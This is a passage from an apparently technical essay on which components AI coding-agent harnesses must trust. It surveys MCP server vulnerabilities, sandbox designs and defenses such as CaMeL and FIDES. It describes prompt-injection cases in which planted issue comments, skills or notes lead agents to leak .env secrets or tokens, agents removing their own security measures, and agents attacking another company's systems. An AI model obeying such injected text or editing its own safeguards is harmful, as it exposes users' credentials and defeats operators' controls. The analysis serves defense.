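The filesystem server lets an operator name the folders it may access. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), the server treated any path that began with the same characters as an allowed folder's path as inside that folder, so allowing `project` also allowed the neighbouring folder `project-private`. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) describes a second flaw, in which the server treated anything that appeared in an allowed folder as stored there, even though it could be a symbolic link, an entry that points to a file elsewhere. Elad Beber of the security company Cymulate reported both flaws, and version 2025.7.1 fixes them. Claude Code's own path checks have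 had both flaws, as Huang and colleagues note, so moving such a check from the server into the harness doesn't by itself make it correct.

The git server does version control for an agent, much like the push server in the running example. It had three flaws:

- Most of its tools worked only on an existing repository, which limited the folders they could affect. The tool for creating repositories had no such limit, and any folder it turned into a repository became available to the other tools. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025) reports that the maintainers removed this tool, because they intended the server only for existing repositories.
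- The tools for comparing and switching between versions of the code assumed that an argument would be the name of a version. git can also read an argument as an option, and some options make it write files. The fix in GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) rejects any argument that starts with a hyphen and confirms that the rest names a real version.
- An operator could restrict the server to one repository when starting it, but the server did not compare later requests with that restriction. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) describes the fix, which works out where each requested path really leads and checks that it is inside the permitted repository.

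The last of these resembles the ignored settings that Zhang and colleagues found in frameworks, except that the ignored setting was a security restriction. An operator who set it had good reason to believe it worked.

The Hacker News (2026) says these flaws were reported privately in June 2025. They were fixed in versions 2025.9.25 and 2025.12.18. If those version numbers are release dates, one fix came about three months after the report and the other two came about six months after it.

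The filesystem server's two mistakes and the git server's mistake about arguments are parser differentials. In each case, the server interpreted a piece of text one way, and the operating system or git then interpreted it another way. The git server's other two flaws were simpler, because a necessary check was missing. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) concludes that a path check has to examine the path in the form that the underlying tool will use. Such a check takes little code, but neither reference server had a correct version at first, so a reviewer shouldn't assume that a small server is correct.

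### Why disclosures are not a rate

Five advisories about two servers are too few to estimate how common such flaws are elsewhere. He et al. tried to collect every MCP vulnerability recorded from January 2025 to February 2026 in the CVE database, the main public list of software flaws. Their search returned 119 records, but many used MCP to mean something else, and only 24 remained after filtering. Of these, 21 were rated high or critical, and 18 involved input that the software had not properly checked.

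Published reports do not show that most flaws in MCP software are severe, because people are more likely to look for severe flaws, report them and ask for a CVE number. He et al. also advise caution because their sample is small and depends on what people disclosed. The ratings are uncertain too. He et al. call all three git server flaws critical, a rating that normally starts at 9 out of 10, but The Hacker News gives the first two 8.8 and 8.1 under version 3 of the standard scoring system and 6.5 and 6.4 under version 4. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the first flaw as medium.

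The number of disclosures depends heavily on where researchers look. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) collected 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers from the CVE database and the security reports of 100 projects chosen from the most-starred on GitHub. An obscure server with no known flaws may never have been examined carefully. Payments to researchers also affect the number of disclosures. Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-68145* credits a researcher by their profile on HackerOne, a platform through which companies pay for reports of flaws. A company that pays well and publishes every advisory will probably have a longer list of flaws than one that fixes them quietly, even if its software is better.

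One CVE number might also cover a serious flaw present in hundreds of MCP servers, because developers build these servers from shared libraries. *MCPGuard* (2026) examined the libraries and found places where they did not check data as the specification requires. It then probed 32 public servers built in TypeScript, and all 32 accepted two kinds of malformed data in the opening exchange. The probes showed that checks were missing but did not demonstrate successful attacks.

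### Surveys of MCP servers

A survey gives a better estimate of how common a problem is, because it starts from a list of servers instead of a list of known flaws. The newest large survey is by Huang and colleagues, who catalogued 21,097 servers from nine registries. They tried to start 7,222 local open-source servers, then used software built on a language model to classify the purpose and file access of the 4,806 that reached the next stage. Of these, 787 (16.4%) had some access to files although their main purpose had nothing to do with files.

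That figure is a reason for further checking and not a vulnerability rate, since many programs have good reasons to save something to disk. To find real flaws, Huang and colleagues selected suspicious tools, estimated which files each one legitimately needed, and planted fake credentials outside those limits. A tool counted as vulnerable only if it passed three tests:

1. Without a sandbox, a hostile request made the tool return the fake credentials.
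2. Inside a sandbox that enforced the estimated limits, an ordinary request still worked.
3. Inside the same sandbox, the hostile request no longer revealed the credentials.

The tests confirmed 150 leaks. Dividing 150 by 4,806 would not give a rate, because one server can account for several leaks and the researchers tested only the candidates that their filters had selected. The limits are also partly a language model's guess about what each tool is for. Still, the tests give strong evidence that the 150 leaks were real under the stated conditions, which include an agent that makes the hostile request.

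*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) estimates how many MCP servers have weaknesses. Of the 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry in August 2026, Kraishan obtained source code for 14,353 and searched it for text patterns associated with eight kinds of weakness. The search flagged 11.1% of the servers for at least one high-severity weakness.

Pattern searches produce many false alarms, so Kraishan checked a sample of 42 findings from each kind that the search had found. If the search flags *k* of *n* servers for a weakness, and a share ρ of the sampled findings are real, the corrected estimate is

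π = (*k* / *n*) × ρ.

The most common weakness was that anyone on the network could use a server without logging in. The search flagged 1,373 servers, or 9.57%, for this, but only 30 of the 42 sampled findings were real, which lowers the estimate to about 6.8%. The estimate for command injection, in which a server lets part of a request run as a command, falls much further, from 1.06% to 0.18%. For all high-severity weaknesses together, the estimate is roughly 7.6%.

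Only one person labelled the sample, and the correction removes false alarms but doesn't add weaknesses that the search missed. More importantly, the eight kinds don't include faulty path checks, so the 7.6% excludes flaws like those in the filesystem server. Kraishan found no server with instructions to the model hidden in its tool descriptions, the most discussed attack specific to MCP, but the search could have missed disguised instructions.

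Padilla sent test requests to 414 remote servers and found 68 reportable flaws. Of these servers, 91.8% did not use OAuth, a common standard for granting access. These surveys cover different servers and look for different faults, so averaging their results would be misleading. They all show that a developer can't assume a server is trustworthy just because it appears in a registry.

A review of a server can also become outdated without any sign on the user's machine. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers and found that 370 had moved to a different network host while keeping the same name in the registry. Most of these moves were probably routine, but the protocol does not notify existing users of them. The registry also does not record each server's tools, so nobody can look up whether a tool has changed.

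### Settings that come with a project

Many coding harnesses read settings files in the project folder as well as the user's own settings, so that everyone working on the project has the same configuration. These files can list hooks for the harness to run and tool servers for it to start. In both cases the harness runs a program chosen by whoever wrote the project's files, with the authority of the person who opened the folder, and it needs no request from the model to do so.

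The Department of Defense's definition of a TCB assumed that administrators would enter the right parameters, but in a harness a stranger may enter them. Harnesses therefore prompt the user to decide whether to trust a folder before they act on its contents, which makes the code for that prompt part of the TCB.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) describes a bug in Claude Code that allowed a project's code to run before the user had accepted the startup trust dialog. The user had to start Claude Code in an untrusted folder, as is ordinary after downloading someone else's repository. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 8.7 out of 10 and lists 1.0.111 as the fixed version.

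GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), an advisory from the previous month, concerns the wording of Claude Code's question, "Do you trust the files in this folder?" The question did not make clear that a "yes" would let Claude Code run files in the folder without asking again. Anthropic had assumed that users would understand this, and it changed the warning. Someone who only wanted the agent to read the files could reasonably have answered "yes" and unintentionally given it permission to run them.

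*Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, a blog post by the security company Mindgard, reports that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI remember that a user trusted a folder and extend that trust to later changes in it. The vendors told Mindgard that this is the intended behaviour, so counts of vulnerabilities do not include it. If the developer approved her library's folder a year ago and now downloads a stranger's proposed change into it for testing, her old approval covers any new settings in the change. A harness could ask again whenever a file that can start a program changes. That would interrupt her less than asking about every change, but the harness's developers would need a complete list of such files.

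Such a list is hard to complete because other programs have settings too. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (September 2026) reported eight flaws across seven coding agents that could let git settings supplied with a repository cause an agent to run commands. Four had no fix when the article appeared.

When a harness runs in an automated job, no user is there to confirm that its start-up files can be trusted. Novee (2026), a company that sells AI-based security testing, warns that the harness may then trust them automatically, before the sandbox is running. It cites a flaw in Google's Gemini CLI that an attacker could exploit without involving the model. Google gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and has fixed it.

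### Reasonable decisions that combined into a leak

Many software projects now run a coding agent automatically when someone reports a bug or proposes a change. The agent runs on a rented machine, often with credentials for the repository and the model provider, and no person approves its steps. In July 2026 Elad Meged, an engineer at Novee, described flaws in these workflows after testing Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's agents on the vendors' own repositories. Expert Insights' *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* notes that he used the default configurations, so the vendors could not blame the flaws on user misconfiguration.

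The clearest case is Anthropic's, which Meged explained in Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*. One part of the workflow approved a command because it looked safe, and another posted the command's output on the public discussion page by default. "Neither decision is wrong alone," Meged said, but together they caused secrets to be published.

Letting the agent run commands that only read is fairly reasonable on the developer's laptop, where she is normally the only person who sees the output, but on a public page everyone sees it. The approval step checked whether the command would change anything. No component checked who would see the result, even though the secrecy policy depends on that. A reviewer who compared each component with its own specification would have found nothing wrong. This is why the Department of Defense's phrase about components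 that *together* enforce a *unified* policy matters in practice.

The wrong assumptions in the other two products were different, but they also concerned what one stage could take for granted about another.

| Harness | Wrong assumption | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A command that only reads is harmless wherever its output goes | Several rounds of patches, with a bounty each time |
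| Gemini CLI | A restriction in the operator's settings will apply when a command runs | A fix, in an advisory that Google called an update to the trust model |
| Codex | The list of protected files covers everything that a later stage will trust | A fix |

Anthropic's patches closed the specific holes Meged reported, and he told Help Net Security that they were not "inadequate or lazy". But he learned from each patch where the boundary between safe and unsafe had moved, and in the final round he could still recover secrets with every earlier fix in place. He argues that paying for each bypass separately encourages a vendor to treat one design problem as a series of unrelated bugs. If so, counts of advisories are misleading in another way, because several advisories may describe the same mistake, while an advisory for a redesign counts only once.

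Meged found the flaws himself and works for a company that sells this kind of testing, so his view that the whole industry shares the problem needs independent support. There is much stronger evidence that the flaws exist, because the vendors issued fixes and Google published an advisory with the maximum severity score. Novee also quotes Anthropic's own analysis, which says that one flaw exposed the job's repository token and any secrets the workflow had supplied. The fixes may not reach everyone. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories.

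Meged recommends that each stage recheck an earlier decision before relying on it, so the step that posts a comment would check whether the text may be public. This is hard to do well, because the step would have to recognise a secret in text that a model may have rewritten, and nobody knows how to track labels through a model. It is easier to give the job little to leak. A job that reads strangers' text can run without valuable keys, with those keys kept in a separate job that never reads that text. The two jobs must not share files that the job with the keys treats as instructions, which was the mistake in the Codex workflow.

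### What a sandbox depends on

A sandbox adds its own software and settings to the TCB, and these can differ between machines even for one product. According to IT Brief New Zealand, Claude Code can use Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, while its support on Windows is more limited unless it runs inside Microsoft's Linux environment. A reviewer who examines the Linux sandbox therefore learns little about the Mac one.

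Whether the harness itself runs inside or outside the sandbox is a separate choice. In both cases, the host has to get the following right:

- The kernel or hypervisor. A container shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the host, so a flaw in the kernel may let a program out. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the host then relies mainly on the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines.
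- Mounted files. These are host folders that the sandbox makes visible to the agent. If the developer mounts her whole home directory to save time, the agent can read her keys even though the sandbox works perfectly. Any folder that the agent can write to is also a way to send something out.
- The network filter. It has to cover every route out, including the name lookups that leaked secrets in the case from Christodorescu and colleagues. Allowing a site also means trusting whoever can publish or receive data there. A large public hosting site is a single entry in the filter's list but has millions of users.
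- Every service that the agent can reach. A database, package store or tool server outside the sandbox acts with its own authority, so a flaw in it can undo the sandbox's limits. Services on the same machine often assume that only the user's own programs will contact them. He and colleagues list two flaws in MCP software where a malicious web page could do so too.
- Every host program that later reads the agent's files. A code editor, git or a build tool may treat some of those files as settings or as programs to run, and it does so with the user's full authority.

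Containment failures can also harm other organisations. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how a large group of the company's agents attacked Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) covers Pillar Security's research from the same month on host programs that read a coding agent's output from outside the sandbox.

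The survey by Huang and colleagues counted a leak as confirmed only if the sandbox contained it, so the 150 out of 150 containment figure doesn't measure how effective sandboxes are. The tests do show that each of those tools could do its ordinary work under limits that also stopped the leak. Finding the right limits for each tool took a language model and repeated trials.

Host programs are probably the hardest item to check, because a developer may not know which programs read a project folder. Some editors do so as soon as she opens the folder. The push server uses a clean repository, so it doesn't run hooks that the agent left behind, but this protects only the push. If she runs the agent's new tests in a terminal outside the sandbox, the model's code runs with all of her permissions, even though the sandbox worked as intended. To avoid this, she has to run the tests inside the sandbox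 and, before she uses the project outside it, read the changes to any file that can start a program.

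## Where deployed systems run the harness

A company that runs coding agents on its own servers must decide whether to run the harness inside or outside the sandbox. A harness outside the sandbox usually holds the credentials and sends commands in. If the harness runs inside, a separate runtime can hold the credentials and enforce the rules. This choice determines whether a fault in the harness could break a rule such as the developer's push policy, and therefore whether the harness is in the TCB for that policy.

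Some teams start by putting the harness, the commands it runs and the credentials in one container. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering account of the company's service for hosting agents, describes starting this way. Code the model wrote ran in the same container as the access tokens, so a prompt injection could expose them just by getting the model to read its own environment. An attacker with those tokens could then start new, unrestricted sessions.

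Many arguments for moving the harness out of the sandbox are objections to keeping the harness, tokens and logs together in a single container. Rivet's *Run Your Harness Outside the Sandbox* (2026) warns that an agent can leak a token kept in its sandbox and alter an audit log written there. These warnings apply much less if the tokens and logs move out, even if the harness stays inside.

### The harness outside the sandbox

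*The Agent Harness Belongs Outside the Sandbox* (Luzzardi) describes Mendral's agent, which serves dozens of engineers in the same organisation. The harness runs on Mendral's servers with the model provider's key, the users' tokens and access to the database. When the model requests a shell command, the harness sends it to a sandbox and receives the output. The sandbox contains only what the command needs, and if it crashes, the harness starts another and carries on.

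OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* recommends the same split and says that running the harness inside the sandbox is convenient for prototypes. Rivet, which sells tools for running the harness outside the sandbox, says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Vercel, Cloudflare and Amp all released platforms of this kind within a few months.

Suppose the developer's company hosts her agent this way, and the model requests a push of `fix-412`. An ordinary `git push` would fail because the sandbox has no key. The harness therefore provides a push tool, which works like the push server described earlier but uses a key held in the harness process. That puts the whole harness, including every package it loads, back in the TCB for the push policy.

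Rivet says the agent has no way to run code or touch files on the harness's machine, because the tools only make remote calls. That is true if the harness works as designed. But with the LangChain flaw described earlier, loading saved text could read an environment variable without any tool call. On a server like Mendral's, those variables could hold real keys, which the malicious LiteLLM versions could also have read.

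Anthropic also took some credentials away from the harness. When a customer connects an MCP tool, the customer's token goes into a vault. The harness calls the tool through a proxy, which fetches the token from the vault and contacts the outside service. A faulty harness could still request a harmful action, but it couldn't copy the token and use it elsewhere.

For git, Anthropic uses a repository's access token to copy the code while setting up the sandbox. It also connects the token to git's settings, so that pushes work without the agent handling the token. Anthropic says tokens are never reachable from the sandbox, but it doesn't explain how it keeps this one hidden. Normally, git stores the address of a remote repository, including any token in it, in a plain text file in the project folder. If the token opens only one repository, a leak wouldn't expose the developer's other repositories.

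### The harness inside the sandbox

NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* argues that the harness is "a poor place for a security guarantee". Some harnesses let users replace core parts with plugins, and a program designed to be modified can't reliably protect its own checks from modification. NVIDIA also objects to making the sandbox a tool that a running harness calls, because the harness could fail to call it.

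Some developers also distrust the harness. In the Hacker News thread *The agent harness belongs outside the sandbox*, one commenter on Luzzardi's essay wrote, "I barely trust the harness more than the LLM", reasoning that if the harness can do something the model can't, the model may find the conditions that make the harness do it. A writer at Red Hat wants a separate sandbox layer because the agent's runtime can't be trusted.

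NVIDIA says its OpenShell runs harnesses such as Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw unmodified. NVIDIA's developer guide describes two main programs. A gateway outside the sandboxes stores credentials and policies and creates each sandbox. A supervisor inside each sandbox starts first, sets limits on files and processes, and launches the harness as a restricted child process. The harness's network traffic passes through a proxy, which consults a policy engine.

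NVIDIA's *Providers* explains how the harness can use a GitHub token without seeing it:

1. OpenShell puts a placeholder, a string with no value outside the system, where the token would normally be in the harness's environment.
2. A program such as git sends a web request that contains the placeholder.
3. The proxy checks that the network policy lets this program make this request.
4. It separately checks that the token may go to that host, port and path.
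5. If both checks pass, the proxy swaps the placeholder for the real token and forwards the request. Otherwise, it refuses.

In this arrangement, the LangChain flaw would have exposed only the placeholder. The swap works only for HTTP traffic that the proxy can read, so it would not work for a push over SSH, another common way to connect to a hosting site.

NVIDIA's tutorial *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent* closely matches the running example. OpenShell's default policy lets the agent read from GitHub but not write to it, so the proxy blocks Claude Code's first push before it reaches GitHub. The user then loads a policy that permits pushes to one repository, and the second attempt succeeds, with the harness playing no part in either decision.

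The developer would still have to review the policy carefully. The tutorial's version leaves several gaps for her two rules:

- The repository limit depends entirely on the network policy, because OpenShell's standard GitHub profile ties the token to GitHub's hosts and not to a repository.
- Her original rule allowed pushes only to a new branch. The proxy's rule checks the web address, which names the repository, but git sends the branch name in the body of the request. The rule therefore allows a push to the main branch.
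- GitHub's own branch protection could close that gap, but the agent may be able to turn it off. The policy blocks changes to branch protection through one of GitHub's two programming interfaces, GraphQL, and then allows every kind of request to the repository through the other, REST, which offers the same operation. The token would need administrator rights, which a repository owner's token of the kind in the tutorial has.
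- A section for installing Python packages also lists GitHub's hosts, with no limit on the repository. The tutorial doesn't explain what this permits.

The tutorial's procedure has two further problems. First, it tells the user to paste the token into the conversation with Claude Code, which sends the token to the model provider and defeats the purpose of a placeholder, though the tutorial later points to the automatic method. Second, it has the user copy the sandboxed agent's explanation of the refusal into another coding agent on the host machine, which drafts the new policy. The copied text could carry a prompt injection to the host agent, which may have the user's full authority. Taking the explanation from OpenShell's log would be safer.

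The outer runtime must also be correct, and it isn't small. It includes the gateway, the supervisor, the proxy, the policy engine and drivers for several kinds of container and virtual machine. The supervisor receives real credentials inside the sandbox, so a process boundary separates them from the harness. If the gateway runs in a container and creates sandboxes with Docker, it needs access to Docker's control socket. That access normally gives it full control of the host, so a flaw in the gateway could be serious. NVIDIA acknowledges that enforcement can fail and that a policy can be wrong.

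The table compares the push in the two arrangements, assuming that the developer uses OpenShell's automatic method for the token.

| | Harness outside, with a push tool | Harness inside OpenShell |
|---|---|---|
| Where the secret is | In the harness process on the server | In the gateway and supervisor, while the harness has a placeholder |
| Who checks the push | The harness's policy engine and push tool | The proxy and its policy engine |
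| What a harness bug can reach | Every credential and session open to the server process, perhaps including other users' | The sandbox's files and whatever the outer policy allows |
| What a harmful shell command can reach | The sandbox's files and permitted network addresses | The same, plus the harness's own files and memory unless further limits protect them |

Running the harness outside the sandbox protects it from the commands that run inside. If the harness runs inside too, the credentials can be kept out of its reach. A system can have both protections. With a vault like Anthropic's, a harness outside the sandbox need not hold every credential, and a company could also run that harness in a separate restricted environment.

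Neither arrangement alone satisfies the secrecy policy, because the passwords in `.env` can still leave in a prompt or an approved push. OpenShell can send prompts to a model on the user's own machine, which would prevent leaks through prompts but not through approved pushes.

### Shared state, latency and multiple users

Harnesses often keep notes and reusable instructions in files. At Mendral, several engineers may investigate the same incident at once, so copies in separate sandboxes would soon diverge. Luzzardi put the shared files in a database instead. The model still requests ordinary file operations, which it was probably trained on, and the harness sends each request to the database or the sandbox based on the file's path.

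This works less well when the model uses a shell. A shell command that searches the shared folder runs in the sandbox, where the folder doesn't exist. Mendral tells the model not to use the shell for this and parses shell commands to catch attempts, but Luzzardi admits that neither measure is fully reliable. If two sessions change the same note, the later change replaces the earlier one. A shared database also lets an injected note from one engineer's session influence everyone else's sessions.

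Luzzardi acknowledges that standard harnesses stop working in this arrangement because they expect local files. OpenShell runs them unmodified, which is its main practical advantage over this arrangement. A team using OpenShell could give its sandboxes access to a shared database through the proxy, but the team would have to adapt the harness or add a tool for the database.

The published latency figures favour running the harness outside the sandbox, though they measure different delays. Anthropic reports that the median wait for a session's first token fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th percentile by over 90%. In its old design, every session waited for a container to start and copy the repository, even if it never ran a command. The new harness starts a container only when it needs one. These figures don't show that whole tasks finish faster, or that an already running sandbox would be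 slow.

Sending commands to a separate machine adds a small delay. Rivet puts it at about 10 milliseconds per tool call within one data centre, or about two seconds over a task with 200 calls. Mendral suspends its sandboxes while waiting for the model and can resume one in 25 milliseconds. A harness inside the sandbox can edit files without a network call, but the sandbox has to keep running while the harness waits for the model.

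Keeping the harness outside also creates work for its developers. An agent session can last for hours, during which the company may restart its servers. Mendral saves the session's progress after every turn so that another server can continue it. Rivet warns that on ordinary web servers, two requests to the same agent may reach different machines, which then both run the agent's loop and write to its history.

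When there are multiple users, a harness outside the sandbox can check who made each request before it reads a file or uses a credential. Rivet argues that a harness inside the sandbox can't do this, because anyone with access to the sandbox can reach everything in it. NVIDIA isolates each agent in its own sandbox and caps the permissions of any helper agents. This works if each user has a separate agent, but not if several people share one. But if one server handles everyone's sessions, a single harness bug could expose all of them.

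These accounts describe designs and intentions. Most come from companies with a product to promote, and none reports an independent attempt to break the boundary it describes.

### An outside test of OpenClaw and its alternatives

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on four personal assistants. OpenClaw normally runs under the user's own account with no sandbox. NemoClaw, NVIDIA's package of OpenClaw and OpenShell, stores its credentials only in the OpenShell gateway, according to NVIDIA's *Credential Storage*. IronClaw is a separate program whose developers prioritized security. Nanobot is a small alternative with a core loop of under 6,000 lines.

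The researchers tried 16 attacks on each. Some came from a person allowed to message the agent, and others from a malicious skill, a package of instructions and sometimes programs that a user can add. They restored the agent's virtual machine to a clean state before each test and used a monitor in the operating system's kernel to look for effects such as a write to a protected file. They counted an attack as successful if it worked in any of three attempts.

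| Agent | Isolation in the test | Succeeded | Failed | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | No sandbox by default | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a secure runtime | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| IronClaw | Sandbox for some tools | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | Linux sandbox, turned on for the test | 7 | 8 | 1 |

Comparing OpenClaw with NemoClaw is the most informative because both run the same kind of harness. NemoClaw stopped attackers from rewriting the agent's code, changing its configuration, reading secrets from its environment or the user's home folder, and fetching arbitrary web pages. An outer runtime can control these kinds of access.

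Most of the attacks that still worked happened inside the agent or through a channel it needed. For example, one user could get another user's secret, because both were talking to the same agent and the outer runtime could not determine whose secret it was. The agent also sent unwanted messages to other people through the messaging service it was permitted to use. Sandboxing a harness does not fix how it handles the users and data inside.

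The totals count a leaked system prompt the same as a stolen credential, so they don't measure overall security. They also depend on the model. The main tests used an open-weight Qwen model, and when the researchers repeated the OpenClaw tests with GPT-5.5, only five of the 16 attacks worked without new prompts. The drop shows that some of the attacks needed the model's cooperation, but a designer who treats the model as untrusted can't rely on it to refuse. The study also left out coding agents, as *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out, so its results can't settle which arrangement is safer for the developer's push.

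Nanobot's results help test the claim that a small agent is safer because its user can read the code. A user could realistically read the core, but as with mini-SWE-agent, the core is only part of what she has to trust. She also has to trust the separate tools that provide most of Nanobot's functions, and any skills she adds. If her rules forbid sending private data elsewhere, she has to trust the messaging service and the model provider too.

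All five attacks in the sandboxing group failed against Nanobot, but its sandbox works only on Linux and is off by default. A Mac user could read every line of the core and still run the agent without that protection. Pirch and colleagues note that a smaller code base is easier to review but does not provide isolation. Moving functions out of the core helps only if the separate parts have less authority.

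Several of the attacks that worked on Nanobot exploited missing protections. For example, one skill could read another skill's private file, and a skill could overwrite the agent's memory. Someone reviewing the existing checks for mistakes might miss these problems, because no check covered them.

The code can also change after she has read it. In one test, the researchers told OpenClaw to remove security measures from its own program, and after a restart it ran the altered version. Nanobot resisted this attack with its sandbox on, but the researchers did not test it with the sandbox off.

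## Published designs and what each one trusts

NemoClaw's outer runtime kept many secrets out of OpenClaw's reach, but it could not determine whose secret the agent was about to send to whom. Enforcing a rule about who may receive which secrets requires a trusted component that tracks where each piece of data came from. Several research designs build this tracking, or a stricter check on each tool call, into the harness or a layer around it. They move trust from the model to new code, and their designers differ a good deal in how much of that code they count as part of the trusted computing base.

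### CaMeL: plan first, read later

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, which uses two language models and an interpreter. The first model writes a short program from the user's request. The second reads untrusted data and has no tools. The interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks policies before each tool call.

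Suppose the developer asks her agent to summarise issue 412 and email the summary to Maria, who also maintains the library. The first model might write this:

```
issue = read_issue(412)
summary = ask_reader("Summarise this discussion", issue)
send_email(to="maria@example.org", body=summary)
```

A stranger's comment on the issue asks for the contents of `.env` to go to the stranger's own address. The request would then run as follows:

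1. The planning model writes the three lines before anyone has fetched the issue. It never sees the comment, so the comment can't add a fourth line.
2. The interpreter runs the first line and records that `issue` came from a page where strangers can write.
3. The reading model receives the issue and may well obey the comment. But it can only return text, and the interpreter records that `summary` derives from the issue.
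4. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the policy. Suppose the policy requires that the address come from the user and that the recipient be allowed to read everything the body derives from. The address was in her request and the issue is public, so the email goes out.

If she had asked the agent to email whoever reported the bug, the address would have come from the issue, where a stranger could have planted it. The same policy would have refused the call.

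The reading model is outside the TCB for this policy because the interpreter tracks the origin of any text the model returns. For a policy requiring the summary to be accurate, the model is inside the TCB, because the comment could cause it to leave out the most important complaint and Maria would not notice.

The planning model is in the TCB for the rule "email only people the user named", even though no stranger's text reaches it and so an injection can't change the program. The membership test allows for any fault, and a faulty planning model could write an attacker's address into the third line. The interpreter would presumably treat that address as the user's, because it was in the program from the start. The planning model is outside the TCB if the rule is instead a fixed list of addresses, which the interpreter can check without relying on either model.

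In return, the developer has to trust the interpreter to track the origin of data through every operation in a program. If it loses track when a program joins two pieces of text, untrusted text looks like her own. She also has to trust the wrapper around each tool. The one for `read_issue`, for example, has to report that strangers can write issues. And somebody has to write a correct policy for every tool that can do harm.

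This approach also limits the useful work an agent can do. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) notes that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal architecture and affects its utility. In a coding agent, for example, the planning model can include conditions in its program, but it has to write every branch beforehand, and nobody can write a bug fix before reading the code.

### Six lists of trusted parts

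Six other designs place the boundary differently. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, which labels data and tracks the labels through the harness. Progent checks tool calls against rules that a language model drafts. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present FORGE, which applies written rules to a graph of everything that may have influenced an action. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* proposes Trinity, a gate with a short, fixed list of actions. The other two designs borrow heavily from operating systems. Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes a runtime for agents that can change their own tools, and *AgentKernel* describes a security layer around the whole agent.

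The last column of the table applies the membership test to each list. It leaves out the hardware, which every design needs.

| Design | Built? | Parts its designers declare or assume to be trusted | Assumption about the policy | Other parts that could break it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Yes | User and system messages, tool descriptions, the models | Data labels and tool policies are correct | Planning loop, policy engine, tool wrappers, language runtime, operating system |
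| Progent | Yes | The user's request, the agent's model and system prompt | The first policy fits the task, and someone reviews expansions | Policy-writing model, rule checker, solver, tools, language runtime, operating system |
| Trinity | Proposal, no measurements | Action parser, policy engine, labeller and flow checker, tool adapters, audit log | People can write conservative rules and add exceptions | Store that keeps the labels, source of user identity, confirmation step, language runtime, operating system |
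| FORGE | Yes | Interception code, tracking of influences, reference monitor | It states the user's intent faithfully | The agent's own process, functions that the rules call, tools, operating system |
| Agent libOS | Yes | Runtime managers, host set-up code, issuers of permissions, approving person, resource providers and their policies, accepted modules, Python, storage, operating system | The host grants permissions and rates recipients correctly | Deno, the runtime's third-party Python packages |
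| AgentKernel | Described as an architecture | Remote registry, local kernel, three adapters, eBPF, cryptography | One stage may be too permissive if another is strict | The rest of the operating system's kernel, code that labels memories, language-model classifiers |

None of these lists includes a line count, so their sizes can't be compared with seL4's 8,700 lines of C. The length of a list is also a poor guide to the size of the TCB. Zhang's list is the longest mainly because it includes the Python interpreter, the storage system and the operating system, and the other working systems need equivalents of these too. For a company choosing between designs, the most important omissions are those specific to one design, such as the code that decides which data is untrusted.

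### Following data through the model

Costa and colleagues worked out which tasks an agent can plan without looking at the data. Let *S*(*d*) be the set of action sequences that complete a task when the tools find data *d*. The task is data independent if one sequence works for all possible data:

⋂ *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅, where the intersection covers every possible *d*.

Forwarding the three newest emails to a colleague meets this condition, but fixing issue 412 does not. The researchers classified the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent works in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments while attackers plant prompt injections in the data. They found that 5% of the office tasks depended on the data in this sense, compared with about 44% in banking and 43% in Slack.

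FIDES keeps the ordinary loop, in which the model chooses each step after seeing the last result, and adds two labels to every piece of data. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other can list who may read it. The model's output gets the combined labels of everything in its prompt. If the prompt contains one document for Ann, Bob and Carla and another for Bob, Carla and Dan, only Bob and Carla may read the output.

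FIDES stores untrusted tool results in variables and gives the model only the variables' names, so that one stranger's email doesn't make everything after it untrusted. The model can pass a variable to a tool without seeing its contents, or have a second, isolated model answer a question about them.

Suppose a user asks the agent to check her three newest emails and create a calendar entry if one of them proposes a meeting. FIDES puts the emails in a variable. The main model has the isolated model check them for a proposal and sees only its yes-or-no answer. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the date and names into another variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. A stranger's email can still cause a false "yes" or supply a false date, but it can't pass written instructions to the main model. Costa and colleagues consider a single yes-or-no answer unlikely to carry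 an attack, so a policy may accept it. A long task could contain many such answers, and the policy's author has to decide how many to allow.

FIDES can then enforce two rules before a tool call. A consequential action, such as a payment, may proceed only if everything that influenced the call is trusted. Data may go to a channel only if everyone who reads that channel is allowed to read the data.

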